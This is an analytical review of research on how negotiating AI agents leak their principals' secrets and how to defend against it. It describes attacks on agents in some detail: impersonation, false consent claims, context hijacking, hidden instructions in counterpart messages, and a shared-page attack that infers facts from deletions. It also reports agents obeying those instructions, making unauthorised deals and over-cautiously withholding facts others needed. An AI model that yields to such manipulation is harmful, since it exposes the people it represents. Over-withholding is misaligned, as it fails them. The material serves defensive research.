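| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8 | 4.4 | 95.2 |
| o3-mini | 53.4 | 17.7 | 75.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5 | 2.2 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 19.0 | 83.1 |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, because an assistant that uses more of what it knows makes better plans but also has more to give away. The table supports this only loosely. Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of its plans as GPT-5, but leaked in 56% of attacks, compared with 89% for GPT-5.

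GPT-5 leaked the least of the five models tested in MAGPIE but the most of the seven tested in ConVerse. MAGPIE gave agents private facts as part of their roles, and no opponent had the job of extracting them. In ConVerse, the private facts were scattered through the user's files, and someone kept asking for them. All seven models are now out of date, so the ranking is no guide to current ones, but the differing results are a good reason to test an agent in the kind of negotiation it will conduct.

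The requests worked best when the information was closely related to the subject of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed details in 91% to 94% of attacks on facts that the provider needed only in general form. For example, an estate agent has to know that a couple wants a guest room, but not who visits them, how often and from where. Attacks succeeded 78% to 83% of the time for facts that were related to the task but unnecessary for it, and 58% to 72% of the time for unrelated facts. Attacks on medical information succeeded 96% of the time when the other side was selling insurance and 50% of the time when it was selling a house.

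This is a problem for a negotiator, whose most valuable secrets are usually close to the subject. For example, a supplier has a good reason to ask for the manufacturer's production schedule if it needs to plan deliveries, but the schedule contains the launch date. According to Gomaa and colleagues, the assistants that failed did not check whether the other side needed what it asked for, and gave precise details when a summary would have been enough. The assistants could not check the provider's claims against an independent source, as a real purchasing agent might be able to do.

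The manufacturer's agent could answer with a list of delivery dates and quantities, and leave out what each delivery is for. Gomaa and colleagues recommend this kind of summary. Their advice is compatible with Wang and Jiang's finding that vague phrases cause leaks, because Wang and Jiang's agents often used such phrases when nobody needed to hear about the subject at all. An agent should give a summary rather than the full details when the other side has a real need for the information, and otherwise say nothing.

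On average across the scenarios, 64% of attempts to obtain information succeeded, compared with 33% of attempts to make the agent take a harmful action. Cancelling a user's medical appointment is plainly outside the task of buying a house, whereas answering one more question about the family looks like part of it. A check that covers only what the agent buys, cancels or signs would therefore miss the more successful kind of attack.

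### Attackers and defenders that learn

The attackers in ConVerse used requests prepared in advance. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) let the attacker learn from its failures, and then let the defender do the same. In their simulations, one agent entrusts sensitive information to a second, and a third tries to get it from the second through imitations of applications such as Gmail and Messenger.

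In an initial test of 100 scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini played every part with basic instructions, and some sensitive information leaked in 37.6% of the runs. The leak rate ranged from 32% to 43% with different attacker models, and from 19% to 42% with different defender models. It was lowest with the larger GPT-4.1 as the defender.

Zhang and Yang then had a language model read transcripts of the attacks, work out why some had failed and write better instructions for the attacker. Several such searches ran in parallel for each scenario. When one found a much better attack, the others received its transcripts and built on them. The model then used these attacks to rewrite the defender's instructions in the same way, but it had to write one set for all the scenarios. The whole cycle then ran again.

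The attackers began by asking for the information directly. They later learned to impersonate someone with a right to it, or to falsely claim that its owner had agreed to the disclosure. The defenders began with simple rules about what not to share and ended with a strict procedure in which the agent verifies the other party's identity in fixed stages, whatever that party says.

The table tracks the contest with a score that rises with how much the defender leaks and how quickly. The score is 100% if the defender reveals everything in its first action and 0% if it reveals nothing. The middle column gives the scores for GPT-4.1-mini, the model on which the search was run. The last column gives the range for five other models using the same defence instructions against the same attacks.

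| Attack and defence | GPT-4.1-mini | Five other defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Starting instructions for both | 3.4 | 1.5–21.3 |
| Improved attack, starting defence | 76.0 | 39.4–69.1 |
| Improved attack, improved defence | 2.5 | 0.0–29.3 |
| Second attack, improved defence | 42.2 | 6.8–17.1 |
| Second attack, second defence | 7.1 | 0.0–16.1 |

The starting defence looked excellent until the attacker studied it. The improved defence reduced the score to 2.5%, but one more round of attacks raised it to 42.2%. An agent that resists a fixed list of known attacks may therefore be no safer than one that nobody has attacked properly. A supplier that negotiates with the same customer's agent every month has many chances to study its defences in this way.

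Zhang and Yang report that both the attacks and the defences carried over to other models and scenarios, but the results for other models are mixed. The first improved defence held the score to about 5% or less for four of the five other defenders. It failed only with GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the GPT-4.1 models, which may have had trouble following a long procedure. The second defence helped GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not two open models. The score of gpt-oss-20B stayed at about 12%, and that of Qwen3-32B rose from 9.4% to 11.6%. The second attack was much less effective against models other than the one it was developed on, so a firm could benefit from not disclosing which model its agent runs on. Newer models have replaced nearly all of these, so the pattern of attack and response is more likely to last than the percentages.

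Verifying identities would help the manufacturer against a message in the negotiation that falsely claims its head of purchasing has approved the release of the production schedule. The agent should ignore any such claim that arrives through the counterpart's channel and ask the head of purchasing directly. But in Zhang and Yang's scenarios the attacker was never entitled to the information, whereas a negotiating agent has to share a lot with its counterpart. Verifying a supplier's identity doesn't settle how much to tell it when it asks when the coating has to arrive, and the supplier can't deliver on time without an answer.

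## Limiting what an agent knows and says

The manufacturer's agent has to tell the supplier when the coating must arrive without revealing the product launch that determines the date. Suppose both facts are in a production schedule, where the coating is due within four weeks because the product launches in six. The manufacturer can protect the launch date without the supplier's cooperation. It can control what the agent reads, have a model check each draft the agent writes, reduce the supplier's messages to plain terms, and use ordinary code to stop labelled data from leaving the company.

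*AgentLeak* found that checking only the final output misses many leaks in messages between agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, lists other places where data can escape, including database queries, tool calls and saved notes. If the manufacturer's agent typed the launch date into an order form on the supplier's website, a filter on its emails would not catch it.

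### Giving the agent less to reveal

*Data minimisation*, a long-standing principle of data-protection law, means using no more data than a task needs. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applies it to agents that talk to outsiders by dividing the work between two language models. The first, a *minimiser*, receives the user's task and all of the user's data, and selects the data the task requires. The second talks to the outsider and has access only to that selection.

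They tested this design against *context hijacking*, in which an outsider misrepresents the situation to make a disclosure seem proper. In one example, the outsider claims that aliens have invaded and that the agent must hand over its user's data to save Earth. When a single Gemini Ultra agent held all the data, one such question cut the share of private data it protected from 94% to 45%. With the minimiser, the share was 97%. The user describes the task before the outsider sends anything, so the outsider cannot influence which data the minimiser selects. The second model receives only that data and so cannot reveal the rest.

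The minimiser can still select the wrong data, and this test was fairly easy. The data came as labelled fields, such as a name or a dietary restriction, and each conversation had one question and one answer. With such fields, the minimiser could pass on "delivery: within four weeks" and leave out "launch: in six weeks". But a production schedule usually has both in the same document, often in the same sentence.

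In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model rewrite the data with only as much detail as the task needs, instead of only selecting or rejecting it. For example, a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area". Another model derives the rules for what to share, generalise or block by comparing harmless conversations with hostile ones. The manufacturer's agent would receive the schedule as "100,000 units within four weeks", which is all an ordinary order requires.

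Neither method can withhold a fact the agent has to act on, such as the price limit, or the launch date when the supplier proposes an unusual delivery plan. In AirGapAgent, only the user can approve a change of context, so the agent would have to stop and ask the user.

A careless instruction can also reveal to the agent what the minimiser removed. Liu includes a prompt for a similar selector but reports no results for it. In one of Liu's scenarios, Ethan is disputing a $5,450 hospital bill and has just inherited $41,730. The selector can remove the note about the inheritance, but the agent still receives Ethan's instructions, which include "Do not mention my inheritance". The manufacturer would make the same mistake if it withheld the schedule and then told the agent not to mention the launch.

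### Checking a draft before sending it

If the agent does have the launch date, the manufacturer can instruct it to be discreet, but such instructions often fail. In *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model given a prompt that stressed discretion correctly identified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when it had to carry out a task using the same kind of information. The reasoning that the model wrote before these leaks rarely mentioned privacy. A typical example was "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now".

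The PrivacyChecker tool adds that question to the agent's prompt. Before acting, the model lists every information flow its action would cause and describes each by the five elements of contextual integrity. It then decides whether each flow is appropriate, gives a short reason, and removes or generalises anything that isn't. Given the draft "We need the coating within four weeks because we launch in six", the model should approve the delivery deadline and delete the launch date.

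In 493 test cases, PrivacyChecker reduced the leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% with DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues overstate their results when they claim a reduction of over 75% across diverse models without loss of task performance. Only DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 75%. GPT-4o came very close, and the reductions for the other six models ranged from 39% to 68%. Helpfulness, scored from 0 to 3, fell for every model by between 0.03 and 0.24 points, which is a small loss relative to the reduction in leakage.

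Much of the benefit comes from making the model write down its judgements. When Qwen3-14B made them silently, its leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%. Wang and colleagues found that in 18 of the 36 cases where DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information, the model had wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable. In another 11, it had correctly decided not to share the information but shared it anyway, a failure that had become less common but had not disappeared.

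PrivacyChecker's judgements also depend on text that the other side may have written. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* with a shared page that mixed true and false facts about a person. The attacker asked the agent to tidy the page by deleting the false entries. The agent wrote nothing confidential, but the remaining entries revealed which facts were true. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack revealed 34.7% of the sensitive facts despite PrivacyChecker, which had accepted the attacker's claim that the task was to coordinate treatment. A supplier could try the same thing by listing several possible launch dates in a shared delivery plan and asking the agent to remove the wrong ones.

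### Reducing the supplier's messages to fixed fields

A supplier can disguise a request in many ways, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also prevent the supplier's wording from reaching the agent. Their *Language Converter Firewall* stands between the two agents. A language model turns each incoming message into a set of permitted fields, and ordinary code then checks every entry. For example, a room type has to come from a fixed list, and a price has to be a number. Names can't be limited to a fixed list, so the code replaces them with identifiers such as "hotel_1", which stops an attacker from hiding an instruction in a hotel's name. The code restores the real names when the agent replies.

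For the coating, the fields might be price, quantity, delivery time, payment period and warranty. Suppose the supplier writes, "We can do $88 with delivery in five weeks. We give priority to customers with a launch coming up, so let us know if that's you." The manufacturer's agent would receive only "price: 88; delivery: 5 weeks". The remark about launches fits no field, so it never reaches the agent and can't prompt it to reveal a launch.

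This firewall doesn't stop the agent from volunteering the launch date, so Abdelnabi and colleagues combine it with the data rewriting described above. With both in place, ConVerse's privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 10% of the time, down from 84%, and its attempts to make the agent take harmful actions succeeded 3% of the time, down from 60%. The quality of the agents' plans stayed the same or improved.

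The code catches text that breaks the format but not a wrong entry in the right format, so the protection depends partly on the converting model. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that it does not, because the code catches any error or manipulation that gets past the model. But if the model turned $88 into $78, the code would accept it, and the agent would bargain over an offer that nobody had made. The code also cannot check whether a correctly converted statement is true.

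Fixed fields also share a weakness of Kasbah's six settings. A model learns the permitted fields from earlier conversations, so a proposal unlike any in those conversations may not fit the fields. If there is only one field for delivery time, an offer of 20,000 units in three weeks and the rest in ten will reach the agent incomplete or not at all. The method suits repeat orders of standard goods better than negotiations in which the parties hope to find an unusual arrangement.

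### Labels that follow the data

*Information flow control* means labelling data by sensitivity and using ordinary code to enforce where data with each label may go. Shim and colleagues built such a system, FlowSeal, after showing how badly prompts can fail. One of their targets was the strict procedure produced by Zhang and Yang's search, which has the agent verify identities and ask for consent. Because that procedure starts when the agent receives a request for information, Shim and colleagues avoided making anything that looked like a request. In one attack, they invited the agent to fill in its section of a shared document. In another, they emailed the agent an instruction to reply only "completed" and put the request to write out the details on a separate page.

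FlowSeal has three levels of sensitivity: *outside* is the lowest, *agent* is in the middle, and *protected* is the highest. Anything the agent produces takes the highest label among its sources, so a summary of a public price list and a protected schedule is itself protected. If ℓ(*c*) is the label of a message and ℓ(*d*) is the label of its destination, the code lets the message through only if

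ℓ(*c*) ≤ ℓ(*d*), or a separate checker rules that the message is safe.

The manufacturer first registers the launch date as a protected record. When the agent opens the production schedule, the code finds the record in the text and raises the label on the agent's working memory. Everything the agent writes after that carries a label above the supplier's, even a message about something else. When the agent tries to send a message, the code holds it and gives the draft and the protected records to a checker, another language model that answers only SAFE or BLOCKED. If the checker blocks the draft, the agent can rewrite it or ask the record's owner for permission.

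The supplier cannot persuade the checker, because the checker does not read the conversation. The checker also runs whether or not the agent notices that it is disclosing something. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The code guarantees that a check takes place, but the result still depends on a language model.

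The table compares FlowSeal with two sets of instructions from Zhang and Yang's method. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of sensitive facts each attack extracted. The last two give the percentage of ordinary tasks the agents completed and the percentage of sensitive facts they shared when someone legitimately needed them and the owner was willing to consent.

| Defence | Shared document | Deleting false entries | Two channels | Ordinary tasks | Authorised sharing |
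|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple consent rules | 31.8 | 54.7 | 13.3 | 75.9 | 63.2 |
| Strict procedure | 52.2 | 75.6 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 66.6 |
| FlowSeal | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 72.4 | 32.7 |

FlowSeal blocked nearly all the leaks, and agents using it completed almost as many ordinary tasks as agents using the simple rules. But those rules also restrict agents, so the 3.5-point difference understates how much FlowSeal reduces task completion. When Shim and colleagues switched off only the FlowSeal code that intercepts messages, agents completed 81.2% of the tasks, and the shared-document attack extracted 28.4% of the facts.

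The ordinary tasks also required no sensitive information. The figure for authorised sharing is more relevant to a negotiator, who has to disclose some things to get a deal, and FlowSeal did only about half as well as the prompts on that measure. Shim and colleagues attribute this to agents asking for consent less often.

A further difficulty is that the checker has to block anything derived from a protected record, even indirectly. The four-week delivery date follows from the launch date, so a strict checker would block it and the manufacturer could not place the order, while a lenient one would let it through and the supplier might suspect a deadline. The manufacturer can avoid depending on the checker's interpretation by registering the delivery date separately and authorising the agent to share it with suppliers. Someone has to make this kind of decision for every sensitive fact relevant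 to the deal.

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced protection. They found no other that covers both secrets pieced together from several harmless disclosures and secrets inferred over several sessions. FlowSeal does not yet fully provide this coverage. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might split a fact across several messages that each look harmless to the checker.

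### Why a filter on words misses the offers

Suppose the supplier offers a discount if the manufacturer will wait eight weeks instead of four. The agent refuses $3 a unit, then $5, then $7, and accepts $9. From these answers alone, the supplier can estimate that fast delivery is worth between $7 and $9 a unit to the manufacturer, and may guess that something important depends on it. Neither a search for the launch date nor a careful reader who saw the messages one at a time would find anything in them.

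Rewriting an agent's messages doesn't hide the pattern of its choices, which is the same however the agent phrases its refusals. Limiting messages to fixed fields may even make the pattern easier to analyse.

In principle, information flow control also covers offers, since a price that the agent calculates from its limit should carry the limit's label. But the label shows only that an offer depends on the limit, not how much the offer reveals about it. Because every such offer carries the same label, the rule would have to block them all or release them all. Randomising offers reduces how much they reveal, but makes the deal somewhat worse.

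The agent can avoid most of this problem by basing its offers on public raw-material costs instead of the manufacturer's $100 limit. To enforce this, the manufacturer can keep the limit from the agent and put it in a short program that compares the supplier's price with the limit and returns only "acceptable" or "not acceptable".

### Measuring the deal as well as the secret

A test of these defences has to measure how good a deal the principal gets as well as what the agent leaks, because an agent can avoid leaks by saying nothing. Liu designed SovereignNegotiation-Bench to measure both, using duties that a human agent owes under agency law. It has 252 situations from 18 areas of life, each with seven versions of the counterpart, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. For example, Ethan's agent may agree on its own to pay up to $2,650 of the hospital bill. It must ask him about anything between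 $2,650 and $3,600, and refuse anything higher. In one version, the hospital's agent asks about savings and recent windfalls as if the question were routine.

Fixed rules determine what the counterpart offers, so every model faces the same opponent and the loss from each disclosure is measurable. The counterpart improves its offer if the agent produces good evidence, such as a receipt, or asks for a supervisor where there is one. In 30% of the situations the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists.

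Liu's main measure is *faithful success*. The agent must reach a deal within its mandate if one is possible and otherwise walk away. It must also not accept terms beyond the limit, act without a required approval or disclose anything confidential. A second measure, the *surplus*, is the share of the possible gain that the agent obtains:

(*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*)

Here *r* is the principal's limit, *v* is the agreed value and *v*\* is the best value a faithful agent could reach. If the manufacturer's limit is $100 and the best attainable price is $70, a deal at $85 has a surplus of 0.5.

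A scripted agent achieved faithful success in 92% of the test scenarios, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built. The 17 language models ranged from 6% to 75%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had an average surplus of 0.32, compared with 0.70 for the scripted agent. Of the deals the models made, 48% involved at least one breach of duty, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that an agent has served its principal.

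Secrecy alone is a poor measure of an agent, because an agent can keep its principal's limit secret and still accept terms worse than that limit. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, disclosed the limit in only 2% of negotiations, the same as the best model, but accepted worse terms in 26%. The other 16 models all disclosed the limit more often than they accepted terms worse than it. Even the best model sometimes disclosed it. While seeking a credit from an internet provider, it asked for $165, then revealed its limit by threatening a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145. The provider's agent settled at exactly $145.

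Liu also edited the first messages of two other models, adding a sentence that stated the limit. The surplus fell by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other, counting only negotiations in which the model reached a deal both with and without the sentence and had not disclosed the limit on its own.

The table shows what happened when Liu tried to improve Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. The figures are percentages of negotiations, and the last column covers only negotiations in which the counterpart's message contained a hidden instruction.

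| Protection | Faithful success | Deals | Confidentiality breaches | Obeyed hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 59 | 54 | 57 |
| Checklist of duties | 30 | 55 | 49 | 20 |
| Detailed secrecy instructions | 23 | 26 | 35 | 10 |
| Code that blocks unauthorised deals | 33 | 54 | 57 | 35 |

Liu took the secrecy instructions from another benchmark, PrincipalBench. They tell the agent to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger and to refuse questions without naming the subject. The instructions prevented about a third of the breaches but more than halved the number of deals. The code checks what the agent signs, not what it writes, so it stopped nearly all unauthorised deals but did nothing to protect confidentiality. A stronger model might follow the long instructions without losing so many deals, but Liu did not test one.

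The benchmark probably undercounts leaks, because it searches the agent's messages for specific details such as an account balance or a stated limit. Liu notes that it does not score paraphrases or leaks through the pattern of offers. The rewritten schedule and the randomised offers could therefore reduce leaks without improving an agent's score.

### When an agent protects too much

*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured excessive caution separately from leakage. Each agent had a document containing facts the other side needed, facts a policy protected, and irrelevant details. Its privacy score was the share of protected facts it withheld, and its utility score was the share of needed facts it provided. The 7,852 samples combined five kinds of policy with five kinds of attack.

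Frontier models withheld over 99% of the protected facts, while the weakest small models disclosed more than half. Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98% but provided only 75% of what the other side needed. Apertus 70B withheld only 58% and provided 82%. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 scored well on both measures, so in this test an agent could withhold protected facts and still provide what the other side needed.

The 99% figure looks far better than the results from MAGPIE, in which GPT-5 leaked a quarter of its secrets even with explicit instructions to protect them. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the tests also differ. Zheng and colleagues count only disclosures that closely match the original wording, and most of GPT-5's leaks in MAGPIE were hints. Their attacker was always Llama 3.3 70B, which is weaker than the frontier models it questioned. The protected facts in their test were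 also seldom useful for the task, whereas revealing a secret is often a negotiator's best way to argue its case.

The kind of attack mattered much more than the kind of policy. Series of yes-or-no questions drew out more protected facts than any other attack, and gradual questioning over several turns was also effective. A firm that tests its agent only with blunt requests will therefore overestimate how well it protects information. Zheng and colleagues also tried PrivacyChecker on three of the weaker models. It raised their privacy scores by 6 to 28 points and barely changed their utility. The largest gain is uncertain, because the paper gives two different starting scores for that model, 48 and 62.

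*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined how excessive caution harms a group. Five agents with private calendars had to schedule five meetings, each with three participants. Moving an existing commitment carried a penalty that only its owner's agent could see. The researchers compared the results with the schedule that had the lowest possible total penalty, which they calculated from all the calendars together.

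They also ran simple programs with fixed rules, which show the trade-off most clearly. In the games where some commitments cost more to move than others, programs that sent one another their full costs scheduled every meeting, at 0.32 units above the lowest possible cost. Programs that revealed nothing measurable scheduled only 49% of the meetings, at 2.08 units above the lowest possible cost. The seven language models scheduled between 77% and 84%.

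Among the language models, the kind of information an agent withheld mattered more than the amount. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its calendars, but its excess cost of 1.49 was more than twice that of any other model, and it shared the burden least evenly. It proposed times about as often as the others but mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often (6.3% against 29.2%). The instructions may partly explain this, because they forbade agents to share exact costs and allowed only general remarks about difficulty. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and had the lowest excess cost, 0.24, although that figure excludes the 23% of meetings it failed to schedule.

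These agents were cooperating, and Zou and colleagues assume that they told the truth, so the results do not show how a supplier would exploit what an agent says about its costs. But their measure of leakage would be useful in a negotiation. After each round, they asked every agent how likely it was that each time slot in the others' calendars was busy, and added up how far these estimates had moved from 50% towards the truth. An agent that became 80% sure that a busy slot was busy added 0.3 to the total. Unlike a search for forbidden words, this method also counts what agents infer from one another's proposals. The manufacturer could have a model play the supplier in practice negotiations and guess the price limit and the launch date after every offer. If the guesses kept improving, the agent would be leaking information, even if every message had passed the filters.

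## Neutral intermediaries and sealed computation

The manufacturer can filter every message its agent sends, but the agent still has to make offers, and the supplier can learn from them. If the supplier cooperates, the two firms can avoid exchanging offers. Each gives its limit to an intermediary that both accept, and the intermediary returns only a result.

### An arbiter that takes sealed limits

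The intermediary can be a short program with fixed rules. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes one called the Arbiter, which the IT company demonstrated with hotel bookings. The guest sets a maximum price, the hotel submits a sealed bid, and the Arbiter determines whether a deal is possible. Language models find the hotel and discuss the dates, but ordinary code decides the outcome, and the guest must approve the booking before payment. No argument from the hotel's agent can make the code exceed the guest's maximum. The guest's own agent could still mention that maximum in conversation, so a careful firm would send its limit directly to the arbiter without telling its agent.

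An arbiter also needs a rule for setting the price, and splitting the difference looks fair. With limits of $60 and $100, the coating would cost $80. But the supplier knows its own limit and the rule, so it can work out the manufacturer's limit:

2 × 80 − 60 = 100

The price of this order is already fixed, so the harm comes in later orders. If the manufacturer submits $100 again, the supplier can submit $99 and receive $99.50.

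A manufacturer that foresees this will submit a figure below its true limit, as buyers do in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid game, which uses the same rule. The firms then miss some worthwhile deals, and a supplier that knows how its customers lower their bids can still work out the limit.

Failed attempts reveal information too. If the supplier could keep submitting slightly lower figures until the arbiter announced a deal, it would learn the manufacturer's figure. Cognizant restricts repeated negotiations over identical booking conditions to stop agents from probing a hotel's minimum this way. A supplier could probably get around such a rule by changing the quantity by one unit, so an arbiter for commercial contracts should limit the total number of attempts.

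### A price drawn at random

An arbiter protects the firms' limits better if those limits don't affect the price. Suppose the arbiter picks a price at random from $50 to $110, with each price equally likely, and each firm can only accept or refuse. The manufacturer then does best to accept anything up to $100 and refuse anything higher. Refusing $90 in the hope of a better price would lose the manufacturer $10 a unit. The supplier has the same reason to answer honestly.

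Each firm reveals at most whether it accepts the price. If the price is $85 and both accept, the supplier learns that the manufacturer's limit is at least $85, but not that it is $100. If the arbiter announces only whether there is a deal, a firm that refuses learns nothing about the other, because its refusal rules out a deal whatever the other firm answers.

However, the firms trade only if the drawn price is between $60 and $100. That covers $40 of the $60 range, so they lose a third of the possible deals. Their average joint gain falls from $40 to $26.67 a unit, a loss of about $1.3 million on 100,000 units. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, given Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Drawing a new price after a failure would not solve the problem, because firms that expected a second draw would refuse mediocre prices in the first.

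A price fixed in advance often does better than a random one. In the standard example, where both limits lie between 0 and 1, a price drawn evenly from that range realises half of the possible gains, while a price fixed at 1/2 realises three quarters. The random draw is useful mainly when the firms cannot agree on a fixed price because each pushes for one that favours it.

### Comparing limits without an arbiter

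An arbiter that receives both limits could sell them or lose them to a hacker. *Secure multi-party computation* makes the arbiter unnecessary by using cryptography to let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the classic example, the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. The two firms face the same problem if they want to know whether a bargaining range exists before they negotiate.

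One common method is a *garbled circuit*. To keep the example small, suppose everyone knows that the supplier's limit is either $60 or $90 and the manufacturer's is either $75 or $100.

1. The supplier writes down the answer for each of the four combinations. A deal is possible in all of them except $90 and $75.
2. It creates four random keys, one for each possible limit of each firm. It encrypts each answer so that only the two matching keys together can open it, shuffles the four encrypted answers and sends them to the manufacturer.
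3. It also sends the key for its own limit, $60. The key is just a random number, so the manufacturer cannot tell which limit it stands for.
4. The manufacturer collects the key for $100 by *oblivious transfer*, a procedure in which the sender offers two items and the receiver gets exactly one, without the sender finding out which.
5. The manufacturer's two keys open one of the four answers. It reads "yes" and tells the supplier.

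Neither firm has shown its limit to anyone. For realistic prices, the software breaks the comparison into many small tables like this one, and opening one table yields a key for the next. The computing power needed grows in proportion to the size of the calculation, so comparing two prices takes little of it. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe the method using two companies that want to count the customer age groups they have in common.

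The simple version assumes that both firms follow the steps. A dishonest supplier could encrypt "no" in all four places, and the protocols that prevent this are considerably slower. The cryptography also can't hide what the result reveals about the inputs. If the two firms used it to compute the midpoint of their limits, the supplier would still see $80 and work out the other firm's limit of $100. They would do better to use the random price and compute only whether both accept it.

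### Why a whole conversation is too heavy

Secure computation can in principle run any program, including a language model, so two agents could bargain in prose that neither firm could read, but it is far too slow to be practical. A model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Multiplying by the model's weights is comparatively fast under encryption, but the steps in between, which take an ordinary computer almost no time, require repeated exchanges of data.

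Some systems use two servers that are assumed not to collude. The software splits every number into two random-looking parts, one for each server, so that neither server learns anything from its own part. For example, 100 might become 3,817 and −3,717. Each server can add its parts alone, but the two have to communicate for most other operations. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) presents a system of this type that is 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the best previous one.

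The remaining gap is much larger than that. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while ordinary models have passed a trillion. They project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take between about two minutes and several hours per token under such protection, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption. At the fastest of these rates, a 200-token reply would take more than six hours. Closing even the smallest gap they report, which is a thousandfold, would take about 17 successive improvements of 1.5 times each.

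These projections are rough because Das and colleagues extrapolated from systems tested under different assumptions, and only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable. But the speeds measured for smaller models are also low. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for a system running a 7-billion-parameter model. The firms can therefore encrypt a price comparison today, but not the conversation in which their agents might discover a better delivery plan.

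### Sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* can handle the conversation. It is hardware that runs a program in isolation and can prove to outsiders which program it runs. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain how it does so. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change what happens inside, and the hardware encrypts the memory it uses. Before sending any secrets, a firm asks for an *attestation*:

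σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the program and changes if anyone alters the code. The nonce is a fresh random number that the firm chooses so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The hardware signs both with a key that never leaves it. The firm then verifies the signature and checks that the hash matches the program it agreed to.

This protection slows computation by less than 7% in benchmarks cited by Duddu and He, whereas encrypted computation is thousands of times slower. In exchange for that speed, both firms have to trust the maker of the chip as well as the mathematics.

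*Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) describes how agents could negotiate under such protection. Each party gives its confidential information to its own language model. The models talk to each other with full context but report only some of the information to the parties. In the coating negotiation, the manufacturer's agent could explain the launch, and the supplier's agent could offer 20,000 units in three weeks and the rest in ten. The agents could also discover that the standard coating softens at 120°C and the product runs at 140°C, but the parties would receive only the contract.

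The contract would still reveal some information. A supplier that has to deliver 20,000 units early will suspect that its customer is in a hurry. But the price is fixed by then, so the supplier can use this information only in later dealings.

### Inspecting an invention before paying for it

Secure hardware may be most valuable for selling a secret like the curing step. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses it to answer Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer cannot judge information without seeing it and has no need to pay after seeing it. The title combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) with AI.

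In their model, an inventor has an idea worth *ω* with an investor's help, but only a fraction *α* of that without it. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and earns *αω*, and the investor earns nothing.

The investor and the inventor can both delegate to agents inside a trusted execution environment. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives the other agent the idea. The investor's agent inspects the idea, and the two agents bargain over the price. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the program deletes everything, including what the investor's agent learned about the idea, whereas a human engineer who had studied the curing step would still remember it after the talks collapsed.

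If the agents split the gain from cooperating equally, the price is

*P* = *ω*(1 + *α*)/2

Suppose the curing step is worth $1 million if the manufacturer licenses it and $400,000 if the supplier keeps it to itself. The price is then $700,000, and each side is $300,000 better off than without a deal. In the earlier example, where the manufacturer couldn't inspect the process, it would have offered at most $200,000.

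Stephenson and colleagues considered other kinds of cryptography, including *zero-knowledge proofs*, which would let the inventor prove a fact about an invention without revealing how it works. But a buyer has to know which facts to ask for. They imagine a customer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, expects a forklift and gets an elephant. Proof that something is possible can also be valuable to a rival by itself. Their example is a controlled nuclear chain reaction during the Second World War.

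They also accept that the companies providing the hardware might break into it. Their remedy is to divide the secret among several providers so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If *p* is the chance of detecting one provider's breach and *C* is the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)/(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, one provider can safely hold a secret worth $10 million, and three can hold one worth $210 million. The figure for three providers assumes that detecting any one breach exposes all the colluders. An earlier step in the same derivation instead uses the chance of detecting every breach, which would reduce that figure to about $4.3 million. Protection for very valuable secrets therefore depends heavily on how well detecting one colluder exposes the others. It would also fail if all three providers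 used a chip with the same flaw.

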